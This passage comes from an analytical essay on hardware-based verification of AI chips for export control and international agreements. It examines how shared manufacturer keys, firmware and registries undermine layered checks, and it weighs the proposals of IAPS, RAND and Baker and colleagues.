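| Key issuer | Yes | Yes, if all three use the same chip key | Yes |
| Designer or foundry | Yes | Yes, if the chip produces all the evidence | Yes |
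| Firmware signer | Yes, if firmware can reveal the key | Yes, if firmware can reveal the key | Yes, if firmware can reveal the key |
| Landmark operator | Yes | No | Yes, if the chip does permitted work |
| Registry keeper | Yes | Only if the other checks use the same registry | Yes, if the chip does permitted work |
| Licence signer | Not involved | No | No |
| Workload auditor | Not involved | No | No |

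The licence signer looks harmless in this table only because of the event the table covers. If it signed a licence for the chip in Shanghai, the chip would run, though an honest location check would still expose it. An open adversary cares about running the chip rather than having it accepted. A dishonest licence signer, or a thief with the signing key, could alone cause the event "a forbidden chip keeps running".

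Duplicating a component doesn't necessarily remove this kind of dependence. The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switches make a physical attack harder, but one stolen signing key would work on every block that accepts it.

The cheapest design shares even more, because the licence limit and the workload report would both use the same readings. According to Ansari, RAND's working paper notes that the H100 already counts its operations, instructions, memory accesses and network traffic, and suggests adding logic that stops the chip at a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest design against attackers, because firmware can reach the counters, which engineers built for debugging. Altered firmware could therefore falsify both the limit and the report. Ansari would use existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative companies and save enclosed guarantee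 processors for cases that need more assurance.

### One key under three layers

The effect of a shared part is easy to calculate. The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate the security of any real system. Suppose that there are three layers, each able to catch the same violation, and that each fails 5 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

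0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 per cent, which is one case in 8,000.

Now suppose that all three rely on one manufacturer key, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has compromised it. Then the probability is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 per cent, 81 times as high. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the key. Anyone who quotes the figure of one in 8,000 is implicitly claiming that the key is much safer than that, which would be very hard to show for a key that a company uses for years.

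The calculation also shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Change to the system | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three layers that share the key | 1.01% |
| Each layer fails 1% of the time instead of 5% | 1.00% |
| Add a fourth layer that uses the same key | 1.00% |
| Halve the chance that somebody compromises the key | 0.51% |
| Add a layer that fails half the time but doesn't use the key | 0.51% |
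| Add a layer that fails 5% of the time and doesn't use the key | 0.05% |

Adding a mediocre layer that shares nothing with the others helps as much as halving the risk to the key, while making the existing layers five times as reliable barely helps. This is a good argument for an inspection or whistleblower programme that nobody would trust by itself. The argument holds only if the new layer is separate. For example, an inspector who identifies chips by their signatures still depends on the manufacturer's key.

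Probabilities suit accidents better than attacks, since an attacker doesn't choose a route at random. An analysis can use costs instead. The attacker then has to pay for everything under an "and" branch but only for the cheapest option under an "or" branch. Suppose it costs $10 million to defeat the location check, $20 million to defeat the licence and $30 million to defeat the workload attestation. Defeating them separately would cost $60 million. If bribing an employee who has access to the shared key cost $15 million, the attacker would do that instead. Making each check twice as expensive to defeat would raise the $60 million to $120 million, but the bribe would still cost $15 million. The key might also work for the whole fleet, whereas the attacker might have to repeat some of the separate attacks on every chip.

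Adding layers also means that more honest owners' chips are wrongly rejected. If each of three checks independently rejects 5 per cent of these chips, 14 per cent will fail at least one. A regulator could reduce wrongful rejections to 0.7 per cent by accepting two passes out of three, but a smuggler would then need to defeat only two checks. If the smuggler has an independent 5 per cent chance of defeating each check, the chance of defeating at least two is also 0.7 per cent, 58 times the chance of defeating all three.

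### Why so many parties went unexamined

The most obvious explanation is that these documents are early. IAPS describes its 2024 report as an initial introduction, and analysing the operator of a network that did not exist would have been premature. O'Gara and colleagues likewise list protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge.

Unfinished designs explain some of the other gaps. Petrie and Aarne can't say how an attacker would corrupt the selection of inspectors when nobody has decided how to select them. But their plans for further work suggest that time alone would not fill the gaps, because none of the four projects they outline covers the custody of signing keys, the honesty of data auditors or the selection of inspectors. The projects cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automatic checking of rules. The development programme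 would cost $10 million to $100 million, and the labour estimates add up to about 50 to 90 person-years, possibly more. Petrie and Aarne also call for outside security specialists to attack the results.

The documents also leave questions to one another. IAPS leaves the security of the chip's key to CNAS, CNAS leaves the detailed analysis of attackers to the Commerce Department, and *Part II* leaves the choice of signers in international agreements to *Part III*. Each decision is reasonable for a document with a limited subject, but the connections between subjects can easily go unexamined. The key issuer, for example, matters to location checks, licences and workload reports, so a study of any one of them can leave the issuer to another study.

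Ansari blames a division between disciplines. Policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write most of the literature on governance and rarely engage with the engineering in detail, while computer engineers rarely consider governance. This explanation fits reports that assume a chip can keep a secret, but it fits the flexHEG work less well, because that work is detailed about the engineering and vague about the institutions. Ansari's survey gives the weaknesses of 20 mechanisms, which is useful for comparing them, but a list of separate mechanisms can easily miss a key that several of them share.

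Some authors may know more than they publish. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of private US government projects with more advanced physical defences, and suggest that governments with classified information may be better placed to judge what is feasible. In the summary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list selected research problems for hardware but none for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence work. They attribute this omission partly to the research being unclassified.

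Secrecy could explain why nobody publishes the cost of opening a particular enclosure, but it explains the institutional gaps much less well. An attacker learns almost nothing new from reading that a registry keeper could falsify an entry or that an inspector might take a bribe. Most of those gaps are probably due to the early stage of the work and the division of subjects.

### Layers that share fewer parts

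Baker and colleagues respond to the problem of shared parts by spreading verification over six layers. They consider how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. One layer is inside the chips, two use separate devices and three rely on people:

- security features built into the chip, which could record its activity for confidential analysis;
- network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work;
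- sensors that measure something like power use, combined with guarded computers that repeat samples of the declared work;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

Each layer, once complete, is meant to verify compliance by itself. That makes the layers a much better basis for an "and" branch, in which an attacker must defeat all of them, than a location check, a licence and a workload report, which each establish a different fact. The separate devices could also work with chips whose makers a state doesn't trust, and whistleblowers don't need a chip key.

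Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely" independent, but some appear to overlap. Their plans for the network taps and the sensors both involve trusted clusters, small groups of computers that the parties can secure together. If both layers used the same cluster, whoever corrupted it could affect both, and even two separate clusters might share a supplier. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, so a government that could frighten its engineers into silence could probably also coach them for interviews. These overlaps are inferences from the list of layers, though Baker and colleagues do note that both personnel layers depend on the accomplices.

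The layers that rely on people to report violations are also least likely to detect the theft of a manufacturer's key, which is the other layers' single point of failure. If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64 per cent when 50 people know. It falls to 10 per cent if an employee copies a manufacturer's key and five colleagues know, and to zero if nobody else knows and the thief doesn't confess. Using the key to run 10,000 smuggled chips would involve many more people, so the violation might still come out later. But it might take some time for anyone to discover that every signature from the affected chips had become worthless.

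*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, also recommends several layers of protection, including flexHEG, software safeguards and institutional oversight. But it adds that without hardware verification, the other layers "rest on an unverifiable foundation". If so, the layers lack the independence that the calculation requires, because a compromised chip would weaken all of them. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem for the layers whose evidence does not come from the chip.

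Designs published since then reduce some of the overlaps. Cankaya and colleagues' duplicate traffic records and Gargiulo and Kulp's external power probe both gather evidence without relying on the chip to report it. However, the traffic record system is still a design, and the experiment with the power probe did not combine it with another layer. Kulp also worked on the Baker paper and on RAND's 2024 working paper, so some of the same people are developing more than one layer.

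Nobody appears to have tested whether the six layers fail independently. Baker and colleagues based their assessment on published research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews. They write that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that attackers could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research advances substantially. They call for hostile testing by companies or intelligence agencies, or through a public contest.

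The clearest experimental evidence of this dependence so far comes from Chuang and colleagues' attack, in which a key stolen from an Intel processor also defeated NVIDIA's checks, because NVIDIA's security features depended on Intel's. A test team could look for similar dependencies among the six layers before all the hardware exists. The team would receive one shared party's powers, such as the manufacturer's signing key or control of a trusted cluster, and try to hide a planted violation. The organisers would count how many layers still detected it, then repeat the exercise for each of the other shared parties.
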